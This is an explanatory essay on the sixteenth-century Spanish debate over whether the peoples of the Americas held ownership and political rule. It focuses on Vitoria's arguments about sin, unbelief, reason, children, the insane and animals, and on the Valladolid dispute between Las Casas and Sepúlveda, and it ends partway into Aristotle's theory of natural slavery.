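# Does Alleged Inferiority Cancel Ownership and Self-Rule? Vitoria, Las Casas and Sepúlveda on the Conquest of the Americas

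## Who was arguing, and what did they mean by dominium?

In the sixteenth century, Spanish theologians, lawyers and royal officials debated whether the Crown of Castile had any right to rule the peoples its subjects were conquering in the Americas, and whether Spaniards could justly keep the land, goods and labour they had taken. Dominican friars on the island of Hispaniola made the dispute public in 1511, and its best-known stage took place at Valladolid, in northern Spain, in 1550 and 1551. Much of the debate concerned *dominium*, a Latin word for rightful mastery over something, which covered both a private person's ownership and a ruler's public authority over a people. Some defenders of the conquest held that Indigenous peoples had no *dominium* because they were sinners or unbelievers, or because they lacked the reason to run their own affairs.

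The main texts come from three men. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at the University of Salamanca, lectured on the question in 1539. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican bishop who had spent much of his life in the Americas, attacked the wars of conquest in a debate at Valladolid, where Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar and the emperor's chronicler, defended them. Vitoria had died in 1546, before the debate.

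### The papal grant, the encomienda and the Requirement

The Crown's first title came from the pope. A title is a legal or moral ground for claiming ownership or rule, as purchase is a title to a house. On 4 May 1493, after Columbus's first voyage, Alexander VI issued *Inter caetera*, which gave the monarchs of Castile and León and their heirs all the islands and mainlands "found and to be found" beyond a line a hundred leagues west and south of the Azores and Cape Verde. In return, they had to send learned and God-fearing men to teach the inhabitants the Catholic faith. Alexander exempted land that a Christian king or prince already possessed, but he made no such exemption for non-Christian rulers, although he described the inhabitants as living in peace. In a clause that Encyclopedia Virginia prints, he made the monarchs "lords" of these lands, with "jurisdiction of every kind". Jurisdiction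 is the authority to judge and punish particular people, so he was giving them rule as well as a mission.

Castile wanted the pope's grant because Portugal also claimed the islands, according to the legal historian Martti Koskenniemi (2011) in *Empire and International Law*. A year later, in the Treaty of Tordesillas, the two crowns agreed on a new line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Both the grant and the treaty covered places that no European had yet seen. Pagden concludes in *Defending Empire* that their makers assumed in advance that whoever lived there had no legitimate claim.

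Settlers wanted labour, and from 1501 the governor Nicolás de Ovando gave them encomiendas, grants of groups of Indigenous people who had to work for the holder. In 1503 Queen Isabella authorised forced labour by decree. History on Trial's *New Spain*, a timeline of the conquest, describes the labourers as slaves, though the Crown's lawyers later insisted that they were free. According to Salem Press, the holder had only to provide a priest to convert the labourers in exchange, and some holders neglected even that.

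In Advent 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told the Spaniards of Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) that they lived and would die in mortal sin for their cruelty. The settlers complained that the Dominicans were attacking the king's sovereignty, and in 1512 King Ferdinand called theologians and jurists to Burgos. According to *Las Casas y Francisco de Vitoria*, by the Dominican scholar Teófilo Urdánoz, they agreed that Indigenous people were free, that the monarchs held political power over them, and that nobody could lawfully enslave them. They kept the encomienda but required that labourers have their own houses and land, time to farm it, moderate tasks and fair pay.

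Two members of the Burgos meeting, the Dominican Matías de Paz and the royal jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios, then wrote treatises to justify Spanish rule. Both started from an old claim by papal lawyers that Christ had received all power on earth and passed it to Peter and the popes after him. On this view, unbelieving rulers held power only by the Church's permission, which the pope could withdraw to spread the faith. Both concluded that the king could go to war to make Indigenous peoples submit, provided he first called on them to do so.

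Palacios Rubios drafted that call, the Requirement. From 1513, Spanish commanders had to read it out before they attacked. The reader announced that God had put all nations under St Peter, and that a later pope had donated these lands to the monarchs of Castile. He told his listeners to accept the Church and the monarchs as their superiors and to let priests preach. If they agreed, they would keep their families and lands, and no one would force them to convert. If they refused, the Spaniards would make war on them, enslave them and take their goods, and the deaths would be their own fault. Some commanders had it read in Spanish to people who knew no Spanish, or to empty villages. Las Casas wrote that he did not know whether to laugh or cry at the Requirement.

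The absurdity of these readings can hide the distinction between ownership and self-rule, which matters for everything that follows. The Crown's own lawyers conceded that Indigenous people could own things. Palacios Rubios, as Koskenniemi notes, even thought that they could justly fight Spaniards who tried to take their goods without cause. But he denied them independent rule, and under the Requirement a people who would not give up its rule also lost its property.

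### How the question reached Salamanca

Conquerors came home with doubts about what they had done, and many went to the convent of San Esteban in Salamanca to confess and ask for absolution. Two friars who lived there, Vitoria and his colleague Domingo de Soto, taught future confessors, who needed to know how grave a sin it was to take an unbeliever's property or to kill him for it. Money was also at stake, because Matías de Paz had already concluded that anyone who kept converted people in servitude owed them full restitution.

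Vitoria had studied and taught in Paris. In 1526 he won the first chair of theology at Salamanca, which he held until he died. It was the most important professorship in the Spanish kingdoms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *School of Salamanca*. Historians call the theologians and jurists who trained under him or followed him the School of Salamanca. Soto, who took the second chair in 1532, was the most important of them, and Melchor Cano was another.

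Vitoria and Soto each raised the American question in a relectio, a public lecture that a Spanish university professor gave once a year on a disputed question, with more room than ordinary teaching allowed. Soto did so first, according to the Universidad de Alcalá's note on his later treatise, *De Iustitia et Iure*. In his 1535 relectio on dominium, he said he could not see where Spaniards got a right to take the American peoples' goods or subject them to Spanish rule. Vitoria gave his lecture in January 1539.

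Vitoria began *On the Indians Lately Discovered* (the older English title) with an objection to holding the lecture at all. According to the objection, the monarchs were devout, their advisers had surely examined the matter, and a professor had no business reopening it. He replied with a rule about conscience. Someone in real doubt about an act must consult the wise before doing it. If they approve, he may act with a safe conscience even if they are mistaken, because his error is then due to invincible ignorance, which he could not have been expected to overcome. He loses that protection if a person of equal authority, or a strong enough argument, gives him reason to doubt again.

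Vitoria thought there was "certainly ground for doubting" the conquest. He acknowledged that well-informed and upright men had run the whole business, but he had also heard of "so many massacres, so many plunderings of otherwise innocent men", and of princes whom the Spaniards had driven out and stripped of their rule. The argument let him question the conquest without accusing any king of bad faith, since Ferdinand, Isabella and Charles V had all followed the advice they had. But that same year, Koskenniemi reports, Charles wrote to the head of San Esteban to stop the friars' teaching on the subject and have their manuscripts destroyed. Two years later Vitoria was advising Charles again, on conversions in Mexico.

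The remaining objection was that competent people might already have settled the matter. Vitoria answered that it was not for jurists to settle, "or at any rate not for jurists only". He reasoned that jurists were experts in human law, which a ruler makes for his own subjects. The peoples of the Americas had never been subjects of Spain, so Spanish human law did not apply to them. Questions about them fell under divine law, in which jurists had too little training, and because the matter concerned conscience, it belonged to the Church.

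Some of this was academic rivalry. Pagden remarks that Vitoria was pulling rank on a faculty that most theologians thought inferior, and that his arguments are more legal than theological. The lecture supports this, since Vitoria cites the Roman law books almost as readily as Scripture. But whatever part rivalry played, his premise that Spanish statutes did not reach these peoples left only the laws that bind everyone. These were divine law; natural law, the moral rules that people can know by reason whatever their religion; and the law of nations (*ius gentium*), rules common to all peoples, such as the protection of ambassadors and travellers. Anyone who wanted to justify Spanish rule now needed a principle that applied to all people, Spaniards included.

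### Las Casas, Sepúlveda and the Valladolid meeting

Las Casas did not teach at Salamanca and probably never attended a university. He studied Latin and the humanities in Seville, sailed to Hispaniola in 1502 to carry on his father's holding there, and held an encomienda himself. He heard Montesinos preach, later joined the Dominicans, and became bishop of Chiapa in southern Mexico. Urdánoz finds no personal relationship between him and Vitoria, apart from a reported visit to the Salamanca convent where the two could have met, and infers that Vitoria had read none of his petitions. Las Casas learned Vitoria's doctrine second-hand, from Soto, Cano, the theologian Bartolomé de Carranza and missionaries the School had trained. He was an independent ally of the School. He kept the idea, which Vitoria rejected, that the pope had some universal authority over unbelievers, but he still condemned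 every war of conquest.

The Crown tried to restrain the settlers with the New Laws of 1542, but settlers in Peru killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them, and the Crown eventually let the encomienda continue, according to Fordham University's introduction to the laws. During this conflict, Sepúlveda argued in a Latin dialogue, *Democrates secundus*, that the wars were just. He relied partly on Aristotle's idea of the natural slave, a person whose reason is so weak that he is better off ruled by another. Juan Antonio Llorente, in his 1822 edition of Las Casas's *Colección de las obras del venerable obispo de Chiapa*, reports that the Council of Castile consulted the universities of Alcalá and Salamanca, which both advised against publication, and refused Sepúlveda a licence. Llorente adds that Sepúlveda had a defence of the book printed in Rome instead, and that Charles ordered officials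 to collect the copies that reached Castile.

Charles halted further conquests in April 1550, according to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*. He then summoned theologians and members of his councils to the Colegio de San Gregorio in Valladolid to advise him. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, names Soto, Cano and the Franciscan Bernardino de Arévalo among the theologians, and Carranza sat with them. According to Soto, the judges wanted to know how priests could preach the faith in the New World, and how its peoples could come under the king, without burdening the king's conscience and in keeping with Alexander's grant. He added that the two speakers had argued about a narrower question, whether Spaniards could lawfully make war on Indigenous peoples first, so as to subject them and preach to them afterwards. That question involved dominium,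 because a war to subject people who rightfully rule themselves needs a justification strong enough to set their right aside.

The meeting opened on 15 August 1550. Sepúlveda spoke for three hours, and on a later day Las Casas began reading from a manuscript, which took him five days, or "five or six" by Sepúlveda's count in the *Controversia Las Casas-Sepúlveda*. The two did not argue face to face, and *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes 2023) makes clear that Sepúlveda never heard Las Casas's speech. Soto wrote a summary of both sides for the judges, and Sepúlveda picked twelve objections out of it and answered them in writing. Before the judges met again in April and May 1551, Las Casas submitted twelve replies, most of them far longer than the answers. Sepúlveda found these when he returned, asked on 12 April to speak once more, and by his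 own account got a hearing, where he discussed what Alexander's grant meant.

Las Casas published the exchange in Seville in September 1552. His volume contains an anonymous foreword that is clearly his, Soto's summary, Sepúlveda's twelve answers and his own twelve replies. According to the publisher's abstract of the English translation, Las Casas had no licence to print it, and Soto was one of fourteen judges. So one of the two parties compiled the main record and gave himself the first and last word. Sepúlveda denounced it to the Inquisition. Soto's summary is the most reliable part, because the judges had told him to leave out his own opinions. But he warned them that Sepúlveda had only outlined his book aloud while Las Casas had read his out, and that a fair comparison required reading Sepúlveda's book. Las Casas also wrote up his side after the debate in the Latin *Apologia*, known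 in English as *In Defense of the Indians*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1493 | Alexander VI grants the western lands to Castile |
| 1494 | Castile and Portugal move the dividing line at Tordesillas |
| 1501–03 | Ovando introduces the encomienda; Isabella authorises forced labour |
| 1511 | Montesinos preaches against the settlers of Hispaniola |
| 1512–13 | The Burgos meeting and its laws; Palacios Rubios drafts the Requirement |
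| 1526 | Vitoria takes the first chair of theology at Salamanca |
| 1535 | Soto lectures on dominium |
| 1537 | Pope Paul III declares Indigenous peoples fully human and rightful holders of their possessions |
| 1539 | Vitoria lectures on the Indians |
| 1542 | Charles V issues the New Laws |
| 1550–51 | The judges hear Sepúlveda and Las Casas at Valladolid |
| 1552 | Las Casas prints the record in Seville |

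### Owning a field and ruling a town

The Salamanca theologians used dominium for both property and political authority, which present-day English names separately. A farmer has private dominium over his field, so he may plough it, sell it or leave it to his daughter. A neighbour who seizes it does him a wrong (*iniuria*), a violation of his right, whereas a hailstorm that flattens the crop only harms him. The lord of the nearby town has public dominium. He makes laws, collects taxes and tries thieves, including the farmer if he steals, but he does not own the field. Soto applied this distinction to kings as well, holding that a Christian prince could not use his subjects' goods except where the defence and government of the community required it.

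Dominium is a matter of right, so holding something by force is not enough. Sagüés Sala (2017) reports that Vitoria defined a right as a power or faculty that belongs to someone according to the laws. A thief can control a field, or a conqueror a town, for years without having dominium over it.

This left Vitoria to explain where dominium comes from. He held that by natural law people are born free and hold all things in common, so he needed to show how anyone could come to rule another person or own a field. Koskenniemi reconstructs the answer from Vitoria's lectures on the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Natural law recommends common ownership but doesn't command it, so people were free to divide things up. They did so without any formal agreement, as some took land into use and others accepted this and did the same. Rulers got their authority from the communities that entrusted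 it to them. Since people everywhere had made such divisions, the practice could not rest on the statutes of Castile or any other kingdom, and Vitoria assigned it to the law of nations. An unbeliever therefore owned his field on the same basis as a Christian.

Vitoria then asked whether, before the Spaniards came, these peoples were true owners in both private and public law, and whether they had true princes. He first gave the argument against them, that natural slaves can own nothing. Against this, he noted that they had been in peaceable possession of their goods, publicly and privately, and that whoever is in peaceable possession counts as the owner until someone shows cause to the contrary. This put the burden of proof on the Spaniards. The only grounds Vitoria thought they might offer were that these peoples were sinners, unbelievers, witless or irrational.

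## What can stop someone from being an owner?

Vitoria's case for Indigenous dominium works by elimination. Having put the burden of proof on the Spaniards, he examined in turn the grounds they might offer. The argument has six steps:

1. Whoever peaceably possesses something counts as its owner unless someone shows cause to the contrary.
2. Before the Spaniards came, the peoples of the Americas peaceably possessed their goods, both publicly and privately.
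3. The only causes anyone could show are that they were sinners, that they were unbelievers, or that they lacked reason.
4. Neither sin nor unbelief takes away dominium.
5. Either lack of reason does not take it away, or these peoples did not lack reason.
6. So they were true owners, both publicly and privately.

The fifth step contains a principle and a fact, and either would be enough. Vitoria argued for both but was more certain of the fact.

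Vitoria did not prove that his list of causes was complete. He only remarked that no other seemed available, yet he mentions another himself when he writes that Muslims and Jews own their property unless they have seized land from Christians. Seizure, however, invalidates only the claim to the thing seized, whereas sin, unbelief and lack of reason were supposed to make people incapable of owning anything. A conqueror who wanted a whole continent needed to claim an incapacity of that kind, since he could hardly prove that each landholder had stolen his land.

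In his famous lecture, Vitoria passed over his account of how people came to own things because he had already given it in his ordinary lectures. According to Langella (2016), in *Il dominium in Francisco de Vitoria*, he argued in the ordinary lectures of 1535–36 that reason alone can show that human beings have a right over other creatures, because they cannot stay alive without using them. Once people had divided things up, a thing could pass to a new owner only by the old owner's will or by a ruler's authority. Unbelievers had not agreed to give up their lands, and no Christian prince was their superior, so Christians could not rightfully take those lands. Vitoria named the peoples of the Americas as an example, three years before the famous lecture.

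### Sin and unbelief

According to the theory of dominium by grace, everything belongs to God, and people have dominium only if he gives it to them. Defenders of the theory thought that God gives none to people in mortal sin, meaning sin grave enough to cost them his grace, and takes away any they already have, just as a human prince gives no towns to rebels and confiscates any they hold. Vitoria attributed this view to the Waldensians, a lay movement that began in twelfth-century Lyon; to Richard FitzRalph, a fourteenth-century archbishop of Armagh, whom he calls Armachanus; and to the Oxford theologian John Wyclif. FitzRalph and Wyclif seemed to him to be thinking mainly of princes. But their reasoning applied equally to a farmer's field, and anyone who accepted it could say that the peoples of the Americas had always been in mortal sin and so had never owned anything.

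In 1415 the Council of Constance condemned Wyclif's version of the theory that ownership and authority depend on grace, and by Vitoria's time, according to Langella, orthodox theologians universally rejected it. Nobody can know for certain whether a king or a landlord is in a state of grace, so on this theory nobody could know whom to obey or whose goods to leave alone. Vitoria argued that God, who commanded people to obey princes and not to steal, would hardly have left them so unsure who the princes and owners were. He added that a bishop in mortal sin can still consecrate priests. If sin does not destroy spiritual power, it is even less likely to destroy civil power, which depends less on grace.

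Vitoria's most important reply concerned the image of God. In Genesis, God makes human beings in his image and gives them dominium over the other creatures. The defenders of dominium by grace inferred that sinners lose their dominium because they no longer display the image. Vitoria agreed that dominium rests on the image, but he held that people are God's image by nature, "by his reasoning powers" in the English of the Blackfriars essay *Human Dignity in the Thought of Vitoria*, and that they do not lose those powers by sinning. With this argument he answered Wyclif, but he also tied ownership to reason, which made it harder to defend the ownership of anyone who seemed to lack it.

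Vitoria followed Aquinas on unbelief. Property and government come from human law, which rests on natural reason, whereas the difference between believers and unbelievers comes from divine law, which does not cancel what reason has set up. Taking a Muslim's or a Jew's goods because of his religion is therefore theft, just as taking a Christian's would be. Soto had already used the same passage of Aquinas in his 1535 relectio. Lantigua (2016) reports in *The Image of God, Christian Rights Talk, and the School of Salamanca* that Soto denied the emperor any right to unbelievers' lands, because unbelief does not deprive people of their goods or jurisdiction.

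Heretics were a harder case, because the law did confiscate their property. Vitoria accepted that a heretic becomes liable to confiscation from the day of the offence, but he held that the treasury may not take anything until a court has condemned him, since confiscation is a penalty and natural law forbids enforcing a penalty before judgment. Until then the heretic remains the owner in conscience. He may live on his property and give it away, but he may not sell it if he could face prosecution, because the buyer would risk losing both the property and the money. Where there is no such risk, a Catholic may buy from him. Vitoria added that it would be oppressive if Catholics could not buy or sell land in a Lutheran state. If even a heretic, who had betrayed the faith, kept his goods until a competent court ruled against him, people who had never heard of the faith had a much stronger claim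 to theirs.

### The stag's grass and the robber's power

To decide whether lack of reason takes away dominium, Vitoria first asked whether an owner needs the use of reason. Conrad Summenhart, a German theologian whose treatise on contracts Vitoria admired, had said no. Summenhart defined dominium as the right to put a thing to one's own use, a definition that doesn't require the user to think. In Genesis, God gives the beasts every green plant for food, so they have dominium over plants. By the same reasoning, the stars have a right to shine, and the lion has dominium over the animals that walk. The Dominican Sylvester Prierias agreed, and thought that even the elements have dominium over one another, as fire has over water.

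Summenhart's view makes more sense in light of his definition of a right. He took the idea from Jean Gerson, a chancellor of the University of Paris, and defined a right as a power that belongs to someone "according to the dictate of right reason". That reason could be God's rather than the holder's own, since God assigns each creature what suits its nature. Lawyers could draw on a similar idea from the Roman jurist Ulpian, who wrote that humans and animals share a natural law covering mating and rearing young. According to the historian Annabel Brett's *Rights of and over Animals in the Ius Naturae et Gentium* (2017), most scholars of the period did not want to say that animals' natural behaviour had no normative force, but they insisted that no animal could make a political claim on a human being.

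Vitoria refused to give animals any rights. His argument has three premises:

1. Dominium is a right, as Summenhart himself admitted.
2. A creature that cannot suffer a wrong (*iniuria*) cannot have a right.
3. Irrational creatures cannot suffer a wrong.
4. So irrational creatures cannot have dominium.

Vitoria supported the third premise with examples. Keeping a wolf from its prey or an ox from its pasture does not wrong the animal, and closing a window does not wrong the sun. If a stag had dominium over the grass, anyone who cut the grass would be a thief, because he would be taking another's property against the owner's will. Vitoria expected his listeners to find this absurd.

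His other arguments are uneven. He said that wild animals have no dominium over themselves because people may kill them with impunity, even for pleasure. But whether people may do that is part of the dispute, and his only support was Aristotle's opinion that hunting is just and natural. He also argued that animals belong to their owners more completely than slaves do, so if slaves can own nothing, animals certainly cannot. However, the rule that slaves own nothing comes from Roman law, and a legislator could change it.

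Vitoria's reply to Prierias is better. If bare power were enough for dominium, a robber would have dominium over the man he is about to kill, and a thief over the money he is able to take. Lions and fire dominate other things only in the sense of having power over them, and calling the lion a king is a metaphor. The definition of dominium matters because the same reply answers a conqueror who relies on his strength, though Vitoria admitted that the dispute could look like one about a word.

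### Children and the permanently insane

If irrational creatures cannot own things, some human beings seem to be in danger too. A small child appears to differ little from an animal, and St Paul had written that an heir, as long as he is a child, is no different from a slave. Vitoria held that children can have dominium even before they reach the use of reason:

1. Children can suffer a wrong.
2. So they have rights over things.
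3. Dominium is nothing other than a right.
4. So children can have dominium.

He gave other arguments that children can be owners. A ward's property must have an owner, and since it cannot belong to the guardian or anyone else, it belongs to the ward. Children can also be heirs, and an heir has dominium over what he inherits. St Paul went on to describe the child heir as "lord of all". Children also already have the image of God. Finally, a child exists for his own sake, unlike an animal, which exists for the sake of something else.

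Vitoria then turned to people who do not have the use of reason and have no hope of ever gaining it. Because he specified that their condition is permanent, he could not say that they own things now because they will reason later. His proposition about them is shorter and more cautious:

1. The permanently insane can suffer a wrong.
2. So they have a right.
3. So it seems that they can have dominium.
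4. Whether they can have civil dominium is a question for the jurists.

Vitoria left the civil dominium of the insane to the jurists, and scholars disagree about what he meant by it. In *Francisco de Vitoria on the Ius Gentium and the American Indios* (2012), Victor Salas takes it to mean the rights of ownership that civil law recognises, which would leave open whether an insane man legally owns his house. Langella takes it to mean jurisdiction, which would leave open only whether such a man can hold authority over others. The wording allows either reading, since Vitoria had used "civil" just as loosely when he discussed Wyclif. The referral is odd on both readings, because by his own account human law did not bind the peoples of the Americas, so a jurist's ruling would not have applied to them.

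Some modern accounts go further than Vitoria did. Victor Salas concludes that the peoples of the Americas would have kept the dominium proper to human nature even if they had been insane, and Langella describes the insane as full holders of rights. Vitoria did say that the insane have a right, but he wrote only that it "seems" they can have dominium, and he did not rest his defence of Indigenous peoples on it. He began his next paragraph with "However this may be" and argued that these peoples did in fact use reason.

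### Three tests of who can own

Vitoria never listed his criteria for ownership, but he used three: control over one's own acts, the capacity to suffer a wrong, and the image of God. The three criteria do not cover the same creatures.

Vitoria took the criterion of control from Aquinas, who held that only rational creatures are masters of their acts, because only they can choose. Animals "are rather moved than move themselves", as Vitoria put it, and a creature without dominium over its own acts cannot have dominium over anything else. This excludes the stag, but it also excludes infants and permanently insane adults, who do not choose in the required sense. Elsewhere Vitoria defined coming to the use of reason as becoming master of one's actions, so by his own definition a child who has not reached that point is not yet master of them. Read strictly, his argument against animals conflicts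 with his view that children can be owners. Soto had the same difficulty. In 1535 he held that nobody owns a thing unless he has the power to use it or not to use it, and that only human beings have this power, through free will, but a newborn does not have it.

Treating the capacity to suffer a wrong as the test for ownership gives the result Vitoria wanted in all three cases. Robbing an infant or an insane man wrongs him, but mowing a meadow does not wrong the stag that grazes there.

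The image of God is harder to apply. Vitoria said that children already have it, but he did not say whether the insane do. If the image consists in the power to reason, the answer depends on what counts as having that power. Vitoria distinguished having reason from having the use of it, so an infant can have the power without yet exercising it. An adult who will never exercise it is a harder case, particularly because Vitoria remarked a paragraph later that a power is useless if it can never pass into action. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, whom Lantigua quotes, raises this problem for the whole tradition. He argues that whatever capacities the image requires, some human beings do not yet have them, some have lost them, and some never have them, so on the traditional understanding some human beings lack the image. Langella answers on Vitoria's behalf that God created every human being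 in his likeness, including those who never show full reason. This protects the insane, but only by making the image depend on what kind of being a person is rather than on what a person can do.

| | Controls own acts | Can suffer a wrong | Has the image of God | Vitoria's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Can own |
| Permanently insane adult | Never | Yes | Yes if human nature is enough, no if the person must be able to reason | It seems so, with civil dominium left to jurists |
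| Stag | No | No | No | Cannot own |

All three criteria give the same result for an adult who farms, trades and obeys magistrates, and differ only for someone who cannot reason. The weakness in the theory therefore harms the defence of Indigenous peoples only if one accepts the conquerors' view that they could not reason, a view Vitoria did not share.

### Does a wrong presuppose a right?

These arguments depend mainly on the capacity to suffer a wrong, which opens them to the objection that they assume what they set out to prove. In Latin, *iniuria*, a wrong, is the negation of *ius*, a right. If a wrong is simply the violation of a right, then saying that an infant can suffer a wrong already implies that he has rights. Anyone who doubted that he has rights would doubt that he can be wronged for the same reason. Langella, who admires the move, calls it a clever play on words.

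The argument still has some value. People are often surer about particular cases than about theories, and most people are very sure that someone who steals an orphan's inheritance has wronged the orphan. Vitoria could work back from such judgments to a conclusion about rights, as a grammarian works back from sentences that speakers accept to a rule that none of them could state. This method works only while people share the judgments, and they did not agree about animals for long. In 1584 Alberico Gentili, professor of civil law at Oxford, answered the argument that animals have no rights because nobody can violate them. As Brett explains, he distinguished two senses of *iniuria*. In the strict sense it is a deliberate act, a kind of contempt, and only a being with a mind can commit it. In a looser sense it is anything that happens without right, and animals can commit it too. Gentili did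 not directly say whether people can commit the strict kind against animals. But once there are two senses, Vitoria needs to say which he means, and a definition based on the wrongdoer's mind does not by itself settle who can be the victim.

Vitoria's argument lacks a reason why infants can suffer wrongs and stags cannot. According to Lantigua, the legal historian Alejandro Guzmán Brito thinks Vitoria's turn to the capacity for injury was new but insufficiently explained. Soto wrote that animals can suffer no wrong because they are not free and so are not their own masters. But this turns the second criterion, the capacity for injury, back into the criterion of control, which infants fail. Lantigua finds the explanation in the image of God, which gives human beings a worth of their own. That covers infants, and also the insane if Langella is right about the image, but it makes the argument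 depend on theology.

Scholars have long disputed what Vitoria meant by a right, and their dispute bears on the same problem. In Aquinas, *ius* is primarily the just thing itself, what someone is due, while in the tradition of Gerson and Summenhart it is a power a person has. Michel Villey, a French historian of law, accused Vitoria of betraying Aquinas by attributing rights of the second kind to the peoples of the Americas, while the Thomist Philippe André-Vincent denied that he had done so. Richard Tuck and Daniel Deckers later took opposite sides on much the same question. Brian Tierney, whose view Langella follows, holds that Vitoria used both senses without putting them in conflict.

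If Tierney is right, one can see why infants were so hard to place. Things such as food, protection or his father's house can be due to an infant without his choosing anything, so he easily has a right in Aquinas's sense. A power to use things as one pleases fits an adult much better. Vitoria's argument is then no longer trivial, because it infers that a child has a power over something from the fact that it is due to him, and that step needs defending.

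Vitoria supplied part of the defence in his lectures of 1535–36. Besides political rule and ownership, he said, dominium can mean, very broadly, any lawful power to use something. Only in this third sense are a right and dominium the same. He thought this broad use was strictly improper, though moral theologians often used the word that way. He gave the example of a wife, who has rights in relation to her husband but is not his lord. Soto separated the terms further by treating dominium as one kind of right among others. He noted that children and slaves have a right to food and protection from parents and masters, over whom they have no dominium.

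The capacity to suffer a wrong shows that a child has rights, but not that he owns a house. His ownership follows from the argument about wards, because the house must belong to someone and the guardian is not the owner. Neither argument shows that a child can govern a town. Cano argued that the peoples of the Americas had public dominium because they had laws and "a moderate use of reason" (*mediocrem usum rationis* in Lantigua's Latin), and therefore jurisdiction. He seems to have thought that some ability to reason mattered for authority over others, though not a great deal of it.

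### The infant and the dog

Vitoria held that children can be owners and animals cannot because a child exists for his own sake and an animal for ours. Brett traces this idea to Aquinas, for whom using something means directing it to a purpose one has chosen. Since an animal cannot do this, it can be used but cannot be a user. As later theologians came to treat rights and dominium as roughly equivalent, they excluded animals from justice altogether. The Jesuit Luis de Molina said that killing an animal wrongs it no more than snapping a twig wrongs the tree.

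Some writers in the tradition were uneasy with this. Soto allowed all things a natural right to preserve themselves, though this may mean only that a deer does nothing improper in running away. A later Jesuit, Juan de Salas, thought it unjust to interfere with what is naturally due to an animal, even though he denied that animals had dominium or could be wronged in the strict sense. In 1672 the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf acknowledged that animals die in agony, and Brett knows of no other writer in the tradition who did. Pufendorf still concluded that humans and animals live in a state of war, in which neither can wrong the other.

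Modern defenders of animals have challenged the comparison between infants and animals on the animals' behalf. Jeremy Bentham, quoted in The Philosopher's *Animals, Property and Personhood*, pointed out that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than even a month-old human infant. If ability decided the matter, the dog would have the better claim, but Bentham thought the question should be whether a creature can suffer. Tom Regan's essay *The Case for Animal Rights* (1985), reprinted by Animals Voice, uses the term "indirect duty views" for theories on which we can do wrong in ways that involve animals but can never wrong the animals themselves. Vitoria's view is of this kind. It implies that taking another man's ox wrongs the man, and that keeping the ox off its pasture wrongs at most its owner.

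There are two obvious replies to Bentham. One is that the infant will reason some day and the dog will not. This is a decent answer for infants, but not for people who will never reason, and Vitoria deliberately chose a case of that kind. The other is that infants and insane adults belong to a kind of being whose nature is to reason, even if something has gone wrong in a particular case. Vitoria seems to have thought this. In a letter of 1534 about the conquest of Peru, he wrote that if the peoples there were monkeys, nobody could do them an injury, but that if they were human beings, he did not see how to excuse the conquerors of impiety and tyranny. His argument there depends only on whether they are human, and he does not mention how well they reason.

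Roger Ruston, in a passage Lantigua quotes, thinks Vitoria's real achievement was to deny rights to animals and stars. Earlier writers had ascribed natural rights to every kind of thing in the universe, and Vitoria made them something that belongs to human beings as such. Tierney adds that if Summenhart had prevailed, the idea of a right might have become too diffuse to be useful in politics. That may well be true as history. But Ruston also writes that if we deny rights to non-human creatures, we must attribute them to all humans, and this doesn't follow. One could deny rights to every animal and to half of humanity as well, as believers in natural slavery came close to doing. Including every human being takes a separate argument, and Vitoria's arguments about children and the insane are the nearest he came to giving one.

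### Ownership without the image of God

For Vitoria, belonging to humankind mattered because God had made humans in his image. A reader who doesn't believe this needs another reason, but the international relations scholar William Bain thinks Vitoria's defence makes no sense apart from his theology. In *Vitoria's cosmopolitan potential realized* (2024), Gregg accepts Bain's point but would drop the theology and treat human nature and human rights as things that people construct together. He hopes that international law built on this basis will protect Indigenous peoples better than Vitoria did. Gregg's approach makes it hard to object to a society that constructs its rules to leave some people out, as Castile was doing in 1513. Vitoria's appeal to something above Castile's laws gave him a way to object.

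Rights could also rest on the ability to reason and choose, which needs no theology. The usual worry is that people reason to different degrees, so cleverer people might claim more rights. Ruston denies that the image of God works like this, and a secular theory can deny it too by treating reason as a threshold, with everyone above it counting equally. This would protect the peoples of the Americas completely, and it would also protect the slow-witted. It would leave out the permanently insane, and also newborn children unless the potential to reason counts.

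Bentham's criterion, the ability to suffer, includes all of them, and the stag as well. Vitoria would have thought that absurd, but his defence of Indigenous peoples is no weaker if deer have rights too. The problem is that the ability to suffer explains only some rights. It explains why nobody may torture an infant, but not how the infant comes to own a house, which requires rules of inheritance and a reason to count him among the people they cover.

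Perhaps the best replacement is an argument from consistency, and Vitoria already had the materials for it. A Castilian in 1539 accepted that an orphan owned his father's vineyard while a guardian looked after it, that Muslims and Jews owned their goods, and that a Catholic could lawfully buy land from a Lutheran. Whatever explained these judgments, he could not consistently refuse the same treatment to a people across the ocean without pointing to a difference between the cases. He did not need to agree with Vitoria about the image of God or any other basis for the rules. The argument depends on judgments its audience already accepts, so it would have had little force in a society that let guardians keep their wards' estates, but Vitoria was not addressing such a society.

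The example of the orphan also left Vitoria's opponents a reply. An orphan owns the vineyard but does not run it, and when a child inherits a throne, a regent governs until he comes of age. Someone could therefore accept everything Vitoria had argued about ownership and still maintain that the wise should govern the less wise. Vitoria had opened the question of dominium with an Aristotelian argument that made this claim, and he returned to it only after dealing with sin, unbelief and unsound mind.

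## Does greater wisdom give a right to rule?

The claim that the wise should govern the less wise reached Salamanca from Aristotle's *Politics*, written about 350 BC. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, whatever their legal position. He was answering Greeks who thought that slavery existed only by law, as a custom of war, and was therefore unjust. He defined a slave as a living possession, a tool that helps the master to live and belongs to him entirely, and a natural slave as a person for whom that condition is "expedient and right".

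Aristotle's natural slave can follow someone else's reasoning but cannot reason for himself. Later in Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle says that a child's power to deliberate is immature, a woman's lacks authority, and a slave has none at all. In his view, a slave is better off with a master because he can't work out for himself what to do, just as tame animals are better off under human rule. Master and slave have a common interest and can be friends when they suit each other in this way, but not when only law and force hold them together.

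Aristotle admitted that natural slaves are hard to recognise. He wrote that nature intends to give slaves strong bodies for labour and free men upright ones, but that the opposite often happens, and nobody can see a soul. He still classed whole peoples as slaves. He thought that barbarians, meaning non-Greeks, had no natural rulers among them, only "a community of slaves, male and female".

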